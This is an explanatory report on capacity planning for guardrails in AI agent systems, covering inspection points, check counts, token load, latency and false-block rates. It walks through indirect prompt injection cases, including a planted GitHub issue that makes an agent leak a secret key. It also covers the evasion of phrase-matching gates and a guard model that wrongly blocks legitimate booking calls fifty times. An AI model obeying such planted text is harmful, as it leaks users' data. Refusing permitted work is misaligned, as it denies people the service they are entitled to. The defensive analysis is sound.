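# Guardrail capacity in deployed AI agent systems: inline checks and sampled audits

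## What guards check in an agent system, and when

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction in several steps by calling tools. It might search a database, run a command or issue a payment, then read the result and decide what to do next. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's text, but an agent acts by itself, so a mistake or a manipulation can move money or leak a file before anyone has read the agent's output. Operators therefore add guards, which judge whether an input, an action or an output is acceptable. A guard can be a few written rules, a small classifier or a second language model.

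Guards take time and computing power, and they have far more to check in an agent than in a chatbot. To decide how much guard capacity to buy and which actions should wait for a guard's decision, an operator needs to know at which points in the agent's run a check can happen and what it can still prevent at each one.

### One instruction through the loop

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. For example, an employee in a shop's support department might type "refund the duplicate order and email the customer". The agent starts with this request and a list of tools. At each step it proposes an action, the action runs, and the agent receives an observation. The model receives the whole history of actions and observations, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂) and so on, before it proposes the next action. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another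 tool call, which is a single request to run something outside the agent.

A plausible run for the refund, made up for illustration, looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Inspection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee types the instruction | User's message |
| 2 | The agent asks for the customer's recent orders | Proposed tool call |
| 3 | The order system returns two identical orders, with the customer's delivery notes | Tool result |
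| 4 | The agent asks the payment system to refund the second order | Proposed tool call |
| 5 | The payment system confirms | Tool result |
| 6 | The agent passes the email job to a separate mail agent | Handoff, outward |
| 7 | The mail agent asks to send a message | Proposed tool call |
| 8 | The mail server confirms | Tool result |
| 9 | The mail agent reports back | Handoff, return |
| 10 | The agent tells the employee that both jobs are done | Final answer |

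An inspection point is a place in the run where the operator can apply a guard. Vendors list different points. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four for an agent (user input, tool call, tool response and output) but only user input and output for a plain model. The Agent Control Specification, an open Microsoft format that lets a security team write its rules once for many agents, adds the start and end of the session and the moments before and after each model call, for a total of eight. Neither list has a separate entry for handoffs. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard framework from Oracle, includes messages and handoffs between agents, as well as the registration of a new tool.

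### What each point can catch

A check on the user's message can catch a request that the agent should refuse, or an attempt to persuade the model to break its rules (a jailbreak). In the refund case, it correctly finds nothing. Problems often arise later in an agent's run, in data that the agent fetches.

Suppose the customer had written in the delivery notes that support staff must also send the account's saved card details to a certain address. The employee never sees the note, but the model reads it at step 3 and may obey it. This is an indirect prompt injection, and a check on tool results looks for such instructions before the model reads them. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents* traces one such attack through a test agent for the monitoring company Datadog. The user asked for a summary of a GitHub issue, an entry in a software project's list of bugs and requests. The issue contained instructions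 to call a second tool that returns a secret key and to include the key in the reply. Datadog's guard passed the user's message and the first tool call, both harmless. It flagged the issue text as a planted instruction, the call for the secret as an attempt to take data out, the returned key as sensitive data, and the final answer as a leak. The key did leak, because Matsuzaki had switched blocking off to observe the whole attack. Blocking at the first flag would have kept the planted text from the model. The demonstration is good evidence of where a threat becomes visible, but it covers only one attack and Datadog sells the guard, so it doesn't reliably show how often a guard would catch one.

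A check on a proposed tool call looks for a harmful action, whatever led the agent to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on its coding agent, lists four possible causes: the agent is overeager and exceeds what the user would approve, it misjudges what an action will affect, planted text has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. A refund to the wrong account does the same damage in all four cases. Call checks can also catch simple errors. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the rule-based guards pass a call, block it, or return a correction, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. The agent can then retry up to a set limit, after which the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

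What a call check can catch depends on the information the guard receives. A request to refund order 4418 looks the same whether 4418 is the duplicate or the original. When Matsuzaki ran the attack on Amazon's managed Bedrock agents, the developer's own code received only the current call's parameters, not the conversation. A guard placed there could screen what a tool returned but could not check whether the call fitted the user's request. Giving the guard more context can expose it to the same planted text that the agent reads. Anthropic hides tool results from its call guard for that reason, and accepts that the guard cannot always tell an identifier the agent looked up from one it made up.

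Handoffs need their own check because it can become unclear who authorised a task when one agent instructs another. At step 6 the mail agent treats the first agent's instructions as it would a user's request. If the delivery notes have already misled the first agent, the task still looks ordinary and authorised to the mail agent. Anthropic therefore checks the task on the way out, when the guard can refuse it, and the second agent's actions on the way back, when the guard only attaches a warning. Kachuee and colleagues discuss a case similar to the refund case, in which one agent queries a database and another sends email. Some of their checks use ordinary code, which can reject a direct message from the database agent to the email service if the operator never allowed that route. A language model then has to judge only the content of messages on permitted routes. If the second agent belongs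 to another company and its inner workings are closed, the operator can inspect only the handoff.

The final answer can reveal personal data or repeat a secret that an earlier check missed. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard framework for agents, applies its guard at this point to the whole run, including tool calls and results. It waits until the end because long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of consecutive tool calls, and checking each one would add substantial delay. That is a fair reason, but by step 10 the agent has already issued the refund and sent the email.

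### Can the verdict still stop the action?

A check is inline if the run waits for its verdict. For example, a refund request is held until the guard passes it, and if the guard refuses, no money moves. An asynchronous check runs during or after the action and cannot stop it, but its verdict can still raise an alarm, prompt someone to reverse the refund, or lead to a better rule. A sampled audit is an asynchronous review of a chosen fraction of actions or sessions. A person or an expensive model might, for example, read one refund session in every hundred.

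Whether a check can stop an action in time depends on the action as well as on the check. A guard on the final answer is inline for the answer, which it can hold back, but it runs too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued. A guard on tool results can keep the text from the model but cannot undo the call that produced it. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a handler that runs before a tool call may deny the call or ask for confirmation, while one that runs after it may only let the result through or alter it.

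Product settings can hide whether a check is inline or asynchronous. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page on the company's kit for building agents, a check on the user's message starts by default at the same time as the agent. This saves time, and the guard can still halt the run if it flags the message, but the agent may already have called tools by then. For any call that finished before the flag, the check was asynchronous. A developer can change one setting to make the model wait for the result, which makes the check inline. Amazon's cloud service offers a similar choice for streamed replies. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), the guard by default holds back each piece of the reply until its scan is complete, which adds some delay.

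An inline check can be slow, and a person can do it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives an example similar to the refund, in which a support agent must get approval before it cancels an order. The run stores its state, waits for a person to decide and then resumes from the same place. A single guard model can also check both before an action and after a run. The one Zheng and colleagues trained receives the request, the tools, the history so far and the proposed call before an action, and the complete record after a run.

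### Timing and coverage

Coverage is the share of actions that a check examines, and it is a separate choice from timing. An asynchronous check, such as a program that scans every session's log overnight, can cover every action. An inline check may cover very few, for example if the shop makes every refund and outgoing email wait for the check but lets order lookups run without waiting. Anthropic similarly exempts read-only tools.

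Operators can leave gaps in coverage without meaning to. OpenAI warns that in its kit, checks on the user's message run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the output run only for the agent that gives the final answer. An agent in the middle gets neither, so the company advises developers to put the check next to the tool that could do harm. Even there, OpenAI notes, the standard tool checks skip some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands. In Foundry, an agent's own set of guards fully replaces that of its underlying model. If the agent's set leaves out tool calls for some category of harm, Microsoft states, nothing scans them for it. An operator who has turned on an inline guard may well have no check on the tool call that issues a refund.

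Matsuzaki suggests that newcomers start by checking tool results and the final answer, and add checks on the user's message and proposed calls later if the risk justifies the delay. This is sensible for an agent that summarises documents, but it would leave an agent that issues refunds without an inline check on the payment itself. Matsuzaki does say that checks before the call matter most for tools that write data or have irreversible effects.

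### Measures of a guard

Two of the usual measures describe a guard's errors and three its capacity and speed.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Share of harmful actions that the guard lets through | 5 of 100 harmful refunds get through: 5% |
| False-block rate (false-positive rate) | Share of harmless actions that the guard stops | The guard stops 40 of 10,000 harmless calls: 0.4% |
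| Throughput | Number of checks the guard completes per second | 6,000 checks in a minute: 100 per second |
| Utilisation | Share of the guard's capacity in use | 60 checks arrive per second at a guard that can complete 100: 60% |
| Tail latency | Delay that only the slowest few per cent of checks exceed | 99 of 100 checks finish within 800 milliseconds: the 99th percentile, or P99, is 800 milliseconds |

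The error rates have different denominators, and a guard can be useless even when its overall accuracy seems acceptable. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-Guard, a model made for screening chat text, on TS-Bench-Dojo, a benchmark of individual agent steps. The averages in their results imply an accuracy of about 71%, but its F1 score, which is zero when a guard catches no harmful cases, was 0.0. Most of the steps were harmless, so a guard could get fairly high accuracy by passing every step.

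Tail latency matters for inline checks because the agent has to wait for the slow verdicts too. The operator must also decide whether the system lets an action through (fails open) or stops it (fails closed) when no verdict arrives. For sensitive actions in security work, OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out. If the guard breaks down, Matsuzaki's sample code for Bedrock passes the tool's output through when the guard is only observing and withholds it when the guard is set to block.

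### An invented deployment

The calculations use a hypothetical large retailer with invented figures. Its support agent receives 200,000 instructions a day, 10% of them in the busiest hour. The agent makes 10 tool calls per instruction on average, so the three-call refund is one of its smaller tasks.

The busiest hour therefore brings 20,000 instructions, or about 5.6 per second. The agent makes 2 million tool calls a day, an average of 23 per second. In the busiest hour it makes 200,000, or about 56 per second. The number of checks depends on which inspection points the retailer uses. If nearly all the calls are harmless, even a guard with a false-block rate of only 0.4% will wrongly stop about 8,000 calls a day if it checks every one.

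## Count the checks that one instruction produces

A chatbot with one guard on the user's message and one on the reply needs two checks per instruction. An agent needs those two as well, plus a check on every tool call it proposes and another on every result that comes back. If it makes T tool calls, one guard at each of these points gives:

checks = 2 + 2T

The retailer's support agent averages 10 tool calls per instruction, so each instruction produces an average of 22 checks. At 200,000 instructions a day, the agent needs 4.4 million checks, compared with 400,000 for a chatbot with the same traffic.

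Each handoff adds two more checks, one on the way out and one on the return, so H handoffs add 2H checks. The refund run had three tool calls and one handoff, which gives 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 checks, one for each of its ten steps. A subagent's tool calls also count towards T. Suppose the retailer's agent delegated part of every instruction to three subagents that make five calls each, while still making its own 10 calls. T would rise to 25 and H to 3, and the number of checks would rise from 22 to 58.

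Operators may also run several guards at one point, such as one that looks for planted instructions and one that looks for personal data. If m guards check the user's message, a the final answer, c each proposed call, r each result and h each handoff message, the count becomes:

checks = m + a + T(c + r) + 2Hh

An unguarded point counts as zero. Because T multiplies only c and r, a second guard on the user's message would add 200,000 checks a day for the retailer, while a second guard on proposed calls would add 2 million.

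### How many tool calls an instruction takes

Zheng and colleagues counted guard calls on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel bookings while reading data that may contain planted instructions. A guard checked every proposed tool call. Tasks averaged 4.22 guard calls with StepGuard, the model they trained, and 5.86 with ShieldAgent-THU, another guard model. That is 39% more, although the agent, tasks and tools were the same.

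They don't explain the difference, but retries are a likely cause. When the guard blocks a call in their setup, the agent receives feedback instead of a result and revises its action, and the guard then checks the revision. ShieldAgent-THU passed only 42.3% of harmless actions in a separate test, so it would force many revisions. Successful attacks may also contribute, if the timed runs included any, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction makes calls the user didn't ask for. On AgentDojo, 18.1% of attacks succeeded with ShieldAgent-THU and 1.2% with StepGuard. In either case T depends partly on the guard, so an operator who measures it with the guard switched off may buy too little capacity.

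*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts turns instead of calls in its benchmark of 580 scenarios, which cover six fields of office work, including customer service, email and finance. A turn is a group of tool calls that can run in parallel because none needs another's output. The scenarios need 2.09 turns on average. Most need one to three, and some need seven. These figures describe the correct path through each scenario, but real agents also skip calls and repeat them. Across six models, omitted calls made up roughly 36% to 57% of failures and repeated calls 20% to 32%. Agents also made more mistakes in longer scenarios, which produce the most checks. The score of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven.

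A limit on tool calls gives a worst case for the number of checks one instruction can produce. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that holds agents to a company's written procedures. The researchers stopped agents after 40 tool calls per task on one benchmark and after 200 on two others.

| Figure | Tool calls per task | Checks by 2 + 2T |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, StepGuard | 4.22 on average | 10.4 |
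| Zheng and colleagues, ShieldAgent-THU | 5.86 on average | 13.7 |
| Naik and colleagues | 2.09 turns on average, each with one or more calls | 6.2 or more |
| Anand and colleagues, lower limit | At most 40 | At most 82 |
| Anand and colleagues, higher limit | At most 200 | At most 402 |

The AgentDojo rows are slightly too high, because a blocked call returns no result to check.

All the averages come from short tasks, and none covers a coding agent or an agent that works for hours. *AgentDoG 1.5* puts long tasks at dozens or hundreds of consecutive calls, and at 100 calls the formula gives 202 checks. Zheng and colleagues give no spread around their averages. The retailer's 10 calls are a reasonable guess for office work with some long cases mixed in, but an operator should take T from its own logs and keep the whole distribution. The mean is enough to count checks because the formula is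 linear in T, but working out how much text the guard must read requires the distribution.

### Designs that multiply the count

Naik and colleagues run three guards before each step in which the agent uses tools. One validates the arguments of the proposed calls, one looks for required tools that the agent skipped, and one looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. Each guard is a request to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, although the paper describes the guards as rule-based. They run at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest, but the operator pays for all three. If any guard finds a problem, the agent gets the combined feedback and can try again up to twice, with three new checks each time. One step therefore requires three, six or nine guard calls.

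If the retailer put three guards on each proposed call and one at every other point, it would run 42 checks per instruction, or 8.4 million a day. If every call passed only on its second retry, the count would be 102 per instruction.

The extra checks improved results. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guards turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Across the six models, they raised overall scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. But Sonnet 4.5 also judged the runs, so the guards may have steered agents towards answers that the same model prefers. The judge agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Most of the authors also work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the benchmark. Because these guards look mainly for an agent's own errors, the gains are weak evidence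 of how well three guards would stop an attack.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies checks in a different way. In its system, one model plans, three workers carry out parts of the plan, and a last model writes the answer. The basic check, called a gate, compares every sentence of a text with 20 known attack phrases. It converts each sentence and phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The gate blocks the text if the similarity is 0.60 or more, passes on only the first two sentences if it is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes on everything if it is lower. A gate takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't call a large language model.

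The system has six places for a gate, and four of them repeat for each of the three workers, which each have a subtask, a tool result, a memory entry and an output to check. With the user's message and the combined answers, that makes at least 14 gate checks for a query that is never blocked. The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scores each surviving worker output five times, and the system uses the average and variation of the scores to decide whether to keep it. This takes up to 15 model calls per query, while the agents need only five: one to plan, three for the workers and one for the final answer. The verifier can therefore make three times as many model calls as the system it protects, and according to the paper, it is the most expensive stage.

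Adding more gates did not always increase protection. On two open models, ChannelGuard cut the success rate of attacks in the user's message from 80% to 3% and from 77% to 10%. Almost all of the reduction came from the gate on the user's message, and removing any other gate barely changed the result. This removal test covered only attacks in the user's message, so it doesn't show that the other gates are useless. The gate on tool results, for instance, blocked all 30 planted attacks on each of five models, although four of those models had resisted every attack without it. Reworded attacks succeeded 57% to 67% of the time on the three models tested against them, almost the same rate as with no defence. All the gates use the same phrase list, so an attack worded to get past one gate is likely to get past the rest.

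### What a block does to the count

In ChannelGuard, a block shortens the run because the system makes no further model calls on that branch. On the two open models, runs with an attack in the user's message finished about three to four times faster. But where the agent is allowed to try again, a block adds checks.

Suppose one guard blocks each proposal with probability b and the agent may retry up to r times. If every retry faces the same odds, the expected number of checks for one intended call is:

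1 + b + b² + … + bʳ

With b at 0.4% and two retries, this comes to 1.004. The retailer's guard wrongly stops about 8,000 calls each day, which would add about 8,000 checks, few enough for the retailer to ignore. In Zheng and colleagues' separate test, ShieldAgent-THU stopped 57.7% of harmless actions. With b at that rate, the result is 1.91, and the load on the call guard nearly doubles.

A retry does not always have an independent chance of passing. ChannelGuard's gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, so an agent that resubmits a blocked text unchanged will never get through. A guard built on a language model can also keep blocking the same calls. Anand and colleagues asked an agent to book an economy flight between two US cities while DynaGuard, a guard model from another research group, checked its calls. The agent first tried to look up an existing reservation and search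 for flights. DynaGuard blocked these calls on the ground that the agent had not asked the user to confirm, although the manual requires confirmation only before a change to the booking database. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached its step limit. By then, DynaGuard had blocked 50 calls in a row and the agent had not booked a flight.

The loop continued partly because DynaGuard's input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so nothing showed it that the agent was stuck. It also continued because DynaGuard required a step the agent could not take. Another guard in the same tests, AgentSpec, correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight. The researchers' own guard returns a specific call that the rules allow, such as the same booking in economy. They chose these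 examples to show their guard's advantages, so the examples illustrate how loops arise but not how common they are.

A guard can also lengthen a run by design. Anand and colleagues built one that blocks the agent from finishing while a required step is still open, and on one benchmark it keeps blocking until the agent has made 25 tool calls. This helps an agent that would otherwise stop too early, but it raises T.

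A limit on both retries and total calls is the important safeguard for capacity. Without one, a single agent that keeps retrying or making new calls can use as much guard capacity as many ordinary instructions. In GuardianAgentBench, a person is alerted after two failed retries, so one human review replaces an open-ended series of machine checks.

### The reading load grows faster than the count

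A guard that judges whether a call fits the user's request has to read what came before the call. StepGuard and the three guards in GuardianAgentBench all get the full history, so the input to each check grows as the run gets longer.

Suppose that the guard's fixed prompt, including its instructions and the list of tools, takes 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Each step of the run, including the call under review, adds 500. The first call check reads 2,500 tokens, the second 3,000 and the tenth 7,000. For T call checks the total is:

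2,000T + 500 × T(T + 1)/2

Ten checks that each read the full history read 47,500 tokens in total. A hundred read 2,725,000, which is 57 times as many for 10 times the calls. If each check read only the prompt and the newest step, the totals would be 25,000 and 250,000. Rereading the history therefore takes a little under twice as many tokens in a run of 10 calls and almost 11 times as many in a run of 100. Using three guards that each read the full history triples the full-history totals, and adding checks on tool results that also reread it roughly doubles them. A server can store its work on the unchanged start of a transcript (prefix caching), which reduces the computation needed for the repeated tokens.

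The spread of T matters because of the squared term. If every instruction takes exactly 10 calls, the retailer's average, the call guard reads 9.5 billion tokens a day. Now suppose that nine instructions in ten take 5 calls and the tenth takes 55. The average is still 10, so the daily number of checks is unchanged. But the guard now reads 17,500 tokens for a short run and 880,000 for a long one, an average of 103,750. The daily total more than doubles to about 20.8 billion tokens, and the long runs account for 85% of it. An operator who plans for 10 calls on every run would buy less than half the reading capacity it needs.

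Long transcripts can also exceed what the guard can handle. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on examples of at most 16,384 tokens in its first training stage and allowed it 32,000 in tests on recorded runs. With the figures above, the transcript would pass 16,384 tokens at the 29th call and 32,000 soon after the 60th. Beyond that point the operator has to shorten the history, which may remove the instruction that explains a call.

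Some guards avoid rereading the transcript. ChannelGuard's gate reads only new text, so its work grows in proportion to the amount of that text, but it cannot tell whether a call suits the request. The guard that Anand and colleagues built keeps a compact record instead. Before deployment, language models translate the company's manual into formal rules, and software turns these into a map of possible states, each of which records what the rules still require. Every completed call then moves the guard to a new state. A small model reads each free-text result once to label it, so the guard never has to reread the whole transcript. This works only for rules that are written down and translated correctly, and the researchers say their method does not guarantee a correct translation.

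### False blocks accumulate

A false-block rate that looks tiny for one check can affect many long runs. If a guard wrongly stops a share p of harmless actions, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a harmless run of n checks meets at least one false block is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check falsely blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions it sees, 3.9% of harmless runs with 10 checks would meet at least one false block, as would 33% of those with 100 checks. If all 22 of the retailer's checks had that rate, 8.4% of harmless runs would be affected, or about 16,900 instructions a day. Adding guards increases the number of checks just as adding calls does. Three independent guards on each of 10 calls make 30 checks, and 11.3% of harmless runs would meet a false block.

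These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. With 100 checks and an average error rate of 0.4%, the share of runs affected could be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%. It would be 0.4% if all the errors fell in the same few runs, with the guard blocking everything in those runs and nothing elsewhere, and 40% if no run had more than one error. Independent errors give 33%, which is near the top of this range, so clustered errors would probably affect fewer customers than the formula predicts, but would affect those customers much more severely.

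False blocks are likely to come in clusters. In the DynaGuard run, one misreading of the manual caused 50 blocks. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, even three false blocks in a row would occur only about once in 16 million sets of three checks. Suspicious text also stays in the transcript, where every later check reads it again. When Zheng and colleagues examined 307 harmless cases that StepGuard had marked as unsafe, 26% contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely. Another 44% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. Guards would therefore probably block the retailer's refunds wrongly more often than its order lookups, and an average over all calls would hide the difference. Guards built on the same model are also likely to share mistakes, so three of them may not produce three times as many false blocks as one.

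A false block also doesn't always make the task fail. Naik and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which measures something different from the 0.4% used here. It counts only scenarios that passed without the guards and failed with them after any retries, which was 2 of 429. It leaves out false blocks that the agent got round on its second attempt. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. An operator needs to use its own logs to measure both false blocks per check, which add to the guard's load, and tasks lost per instruction, which customers notice.

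## Measure what a single check costs

Published times for one check range from a quarter of a millisecond to more than a second and a half. The retailer's agent makes 10 tool calls per instruction, so if each call waits for an inline check, the total delay could be from 2.4 milliseconds to about 16 seconds. Most of the difference comes from how much text the guard reads and writes.

### Where the time goes

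A check by a language model has four parts. The request has to travel over the network to the guard, and the verdict has to travel back. If the guard is busy, the request waits in a queue. The guard then reads the prompt (prefill) and writes the verdict (decoding). Roughly:

time per check = network + queue + (prompt tokens to process ÷ reading speed) + (verdict tokens × time per token)

Prefill can process many tokens at once because the whole prompt is available from the start. Decoding produces one token at a time, each requiring another pass through the model. So a check with a one-token verdict is fast even when the prompt is fairly long, but if the model writes a few sentences of reasoning, they can take up most of the check's running time.

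Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, timed two guards on the same type of graphics processor, an Nvidia A40, over 277 steps of an agent's work. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for screening chat text, wrote 3 tokens on average and took 0.15 seconds per step. Safety Sentry, the researchers' own model, wrote 78 tokens and took 1.57 seconds. It has about half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but took about ten times as long. Each extra token added about 19 milliseconds, a rough figure because the two models differ.

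The order of a guardrail's output also affects how long the agent waits. Safety Sentry writes some reasoning, then a decision (execute, ask the user or refuse), and then an explanation. The agent has to wait for the reasoning because it can influence the decision, but an operator could let a permitted action start as soon as the decision appears, without waiting for the explanation. StepGuard is prompted to write four to seven sentences of analysis before its judgment, so the agent has to wait for most of its output.

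### What a prefix cache saves

In prefill, the work on each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can reuse its stored work from one prompt on any other prompt that starts with the same tokens. The reuse stops at the first token that differs.

The ten call checks in the earlier example read 47,500 tokens. With a perfect prefix cache, the server would process the 2,000-token fixed prompt once and each 500-token step once, for a total of 7,000. Later runs would need only 5,000 because they share the fixed prompt. Real savings are smaller because the stored work takes up memory, the server discards some of it when memory runs short, and a later check benefits only if it reaches a machine that still holds it. The model must also relate each new token to all the stored ones, so a long history still adds some time.

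A badly ordered prompt can prevent the server from reusing most of the text it has cached. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's actions against a company's written policy. The template for one variant puts the proposed call first, followed by the policy and the conversation. The prompts for two different calls share only their opening lines, so the server would have to reprocess the policy and the conversation each time. The template that Zheng and colleagues use for judging single steps puts the list of tools after the history, so the server would have to reprocess that list at every step. An operator can fix both templates by putting the stable text first. This needs no new hardware, but it may change the verdicts, especially if the guard was trained on the old order, so the operator should test accuracy again.

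### Published timings

Rules written in ordinary code are the fastest checks. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed a filter that uses fixed text patterns to find and hide private data such as passport details and access keys. It took 0.24 milliseconds on average, with a 99th percentile of 0.35 to 0.40 milliseconds. They replaced the language model with a stand-in, so the figures cover only the filter. The filter doesn't check whether a tool call is acceptable, and it misses some wordings.

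*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest language-model guard in the table, a model at the ride-hailing company Uber that answers with a single token. The table also includes TS-Guard, a model that judges individual tool calls, from the ToolSafe project. Zheng and colleagues timed it alongside StepGuard.

| Guard | What it checks | Output | Hardware | Time per check |
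|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns (Sidik and colleagues) | Private data in text | Text with private data hidden | Not named | 0.24 ms, mean |
| Phrase comparison (Hossain and colleagues) | Similarity to known attacks | Similarity score | Ordinary processor | About 5 ms |
| Persona Guardrail (Pal and colleagues) | User's message or final answer | 1 token | One accelerator, type not named | 19 to 25 ms, median |
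| Llama Guard 3 (Chen and colleagues) | Agent step | 3 tokens | One Nvidia A40 | 0.15 s |
| StepGuard (Zheng and colleagues) | Proposed tool call | 195.5 tokens | Not named | 0.60 s |
| ShieldAgent-THU (Zheng and colleagues) | Proposed tool call | 249.7 tokens | Not named | 0.90 s |
| TS-Guard (Zheng and colleagues) | Proposed tool call | 221.5 tokens | Not named | 0.92 s |
| Safety Sentry (Chen and colleagues) | Proposed tool call | 78 tokens | One Nvidia A40 | 1.57 s |

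These rows can't be compared directly because the tests used different prompts, loads and serving software, and some results are means while others are medians. StepGuard and Safety Sentry both have about 4 billion parameters, but StepGuard generated two and a half times as many tokens in less than half the time. That is about 3 milliseconds per token for StepGuard and 20 for Safety Sentry. If StepGuard ran at Safety Sentry's speed per token, it would take about 3.9 seconds and would be the slowest guard in the table.

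Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Zheng and colleagues timed three guards under the same settings, and StepGuard was about a third faster than the other two. It is also the smallest of the three and generates the least text.

A guard's share of the total time can also mislead, because it depends on how slow the agent is. StepGuard took up 7.24% of the time for an average AgentDojo task, or 2.53 seconds out of about 35. Safety Sentry added 42% to the step time of an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step. A faster agent would raise either percentage even if the guard had not changed.

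### Uber's one-token guard

Persona Guardrail checks whether a message fits an agent's purpose. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should refuse to give medical advice even if the question is harmless. Each agent has its own lists of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The guardrail reads these lists along with the message and returns "allow" or "block". It runs inline on the user's message and on the final answer, and Uber requires 90% of its checks to finish within 100 milliseconds.

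This limit ruled out models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, which could not meet it consistently because of network and serving delays. Pal and colleagues then compared five models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on Uber's own servers, using requests for one production agent. The harmless requests came from three test sets, so the table gives a range.

| Model | Harmless requests allowed | Off-topic requests allowed | Attacks allowed | Median time |
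|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The chosen model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This helps explain why it was faster than the 8-billion-parameter model. It also let through the most attacks of the five models, which Uber accepted because the smaller ones blocked far too many genuine requests. Qwen3-VL-30B would have roughly halved the missed attacks, but it would have added 55 milliseconds and blocked a few more genuine requests. Uber's choice makes sense for a chat service with a strict time limit. For the retailer's refunds, where a missed attack can lose money, the extra 55 milliseconds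 would probably be worth it.

Uber made the production version fast mainly by caching the instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input tokens. When a request uses text that is already cached, the server has to process only the remaining 7% or so. A router sends each request to a graphics processor that already holds the shared text. Uber also stores the model's numbers in 8 bits to reduce the computation.

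Uber also limits each prompt to 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the limit. The system rejects these long prompts before they reach the graphics processor, so they cannot delay other checks.

Pal and colleagues tested one accelerator at loads from 5 to 50 checks per second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds and the P90 between 57 and 61. The P99 rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 checks per second, passed 100 milliseconds at 30 checks per second, and reached 104 at 50. Utilisation stayed below 65%, so the accelerator still appeared to have spare capacity when the slowest checks took more than 100 milliseconds. The guard met Uber's target because that target applies to the P90. An operator with the same limit for the P99 would have to keep each accelerator below 30 checks per second.

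These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. They are much lower than the 95 milliseconds the same model took in the model comparison. Uber credits its new serving system with a reduction of about 30%, which would only bring 95 milliseconds down to about 67. Different prompts, more reuse of cached text or network time in the earlier test could explain the rest of the difference. A published time is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the operator's own system, even for a known model.

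In production, Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% across various agents. The rates were higher on the researchers' own benchmark, at 3.6% and 4.7%. To find errors in live traffic, a stronger model judges the same messages without access to the guard's verdicts, and reviewers then examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. This method is sound because the sample can reveal mistakes that both models make. But Pal and colleagues don't give the number of messages behind the production rates. The false-block rate also probably leaves out prompts that exceed the length limit. If the system refused all of these and most were harmless, they alone would raise the rate to about 2%.

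The guard checks only the user's message and the final answer, which account for 2 of the retailer's 22 checks. The researchers did not test it against planted instructions in tool results or against unauthorised tool calls, and they plan to add checks on tool calls later.

Its speed may not carry over to those checks either. With the retailer's figures, a call check would need 4,500 tokens by the fifth call, so the last six of ten checks would exceed Uber's limit. A higher limit would allow them, but by the tenth call the fixed prompt, which is the same across runs, would make up only 29% of the input, compared with Uber's 93%. The rest would be history from that run, which the server could avoid reprocessing only if it still had the previous check's computation cached.

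### What a cheaper check misses

An operator can reduce the compute a check needs by giving the guard less text, using a smaller model or asking for a shorter verdict. The evidence is clearest for giving the guard less text.

Kang and colleagues tested their guard on 50 simulated airline tasks, using GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the guard. In 26 tasks the agent had to make a change such as a booking, and in the other 24 the policy required it to refuse. They ran each task four times. When the guard could read the conversation, the agent completed 26% of the runs that required a change. Without the conversation, the guard could not tell whether the customer had confirmed, so it let no change through in any of those 104 runs. Correct refusals rose from 95.8% to 99.0%, so a test that used only forbidden requests would have rated the guard higher without the conversation.

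A more powerful model cannot solve this problem if the necessary information is missing from its input. Let p(H, A) be the probability that a call A complies with the policy, given the history H. Kang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible mean squared error of a guard that reads only the call exceeds that of a guard that also reads the history by:

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

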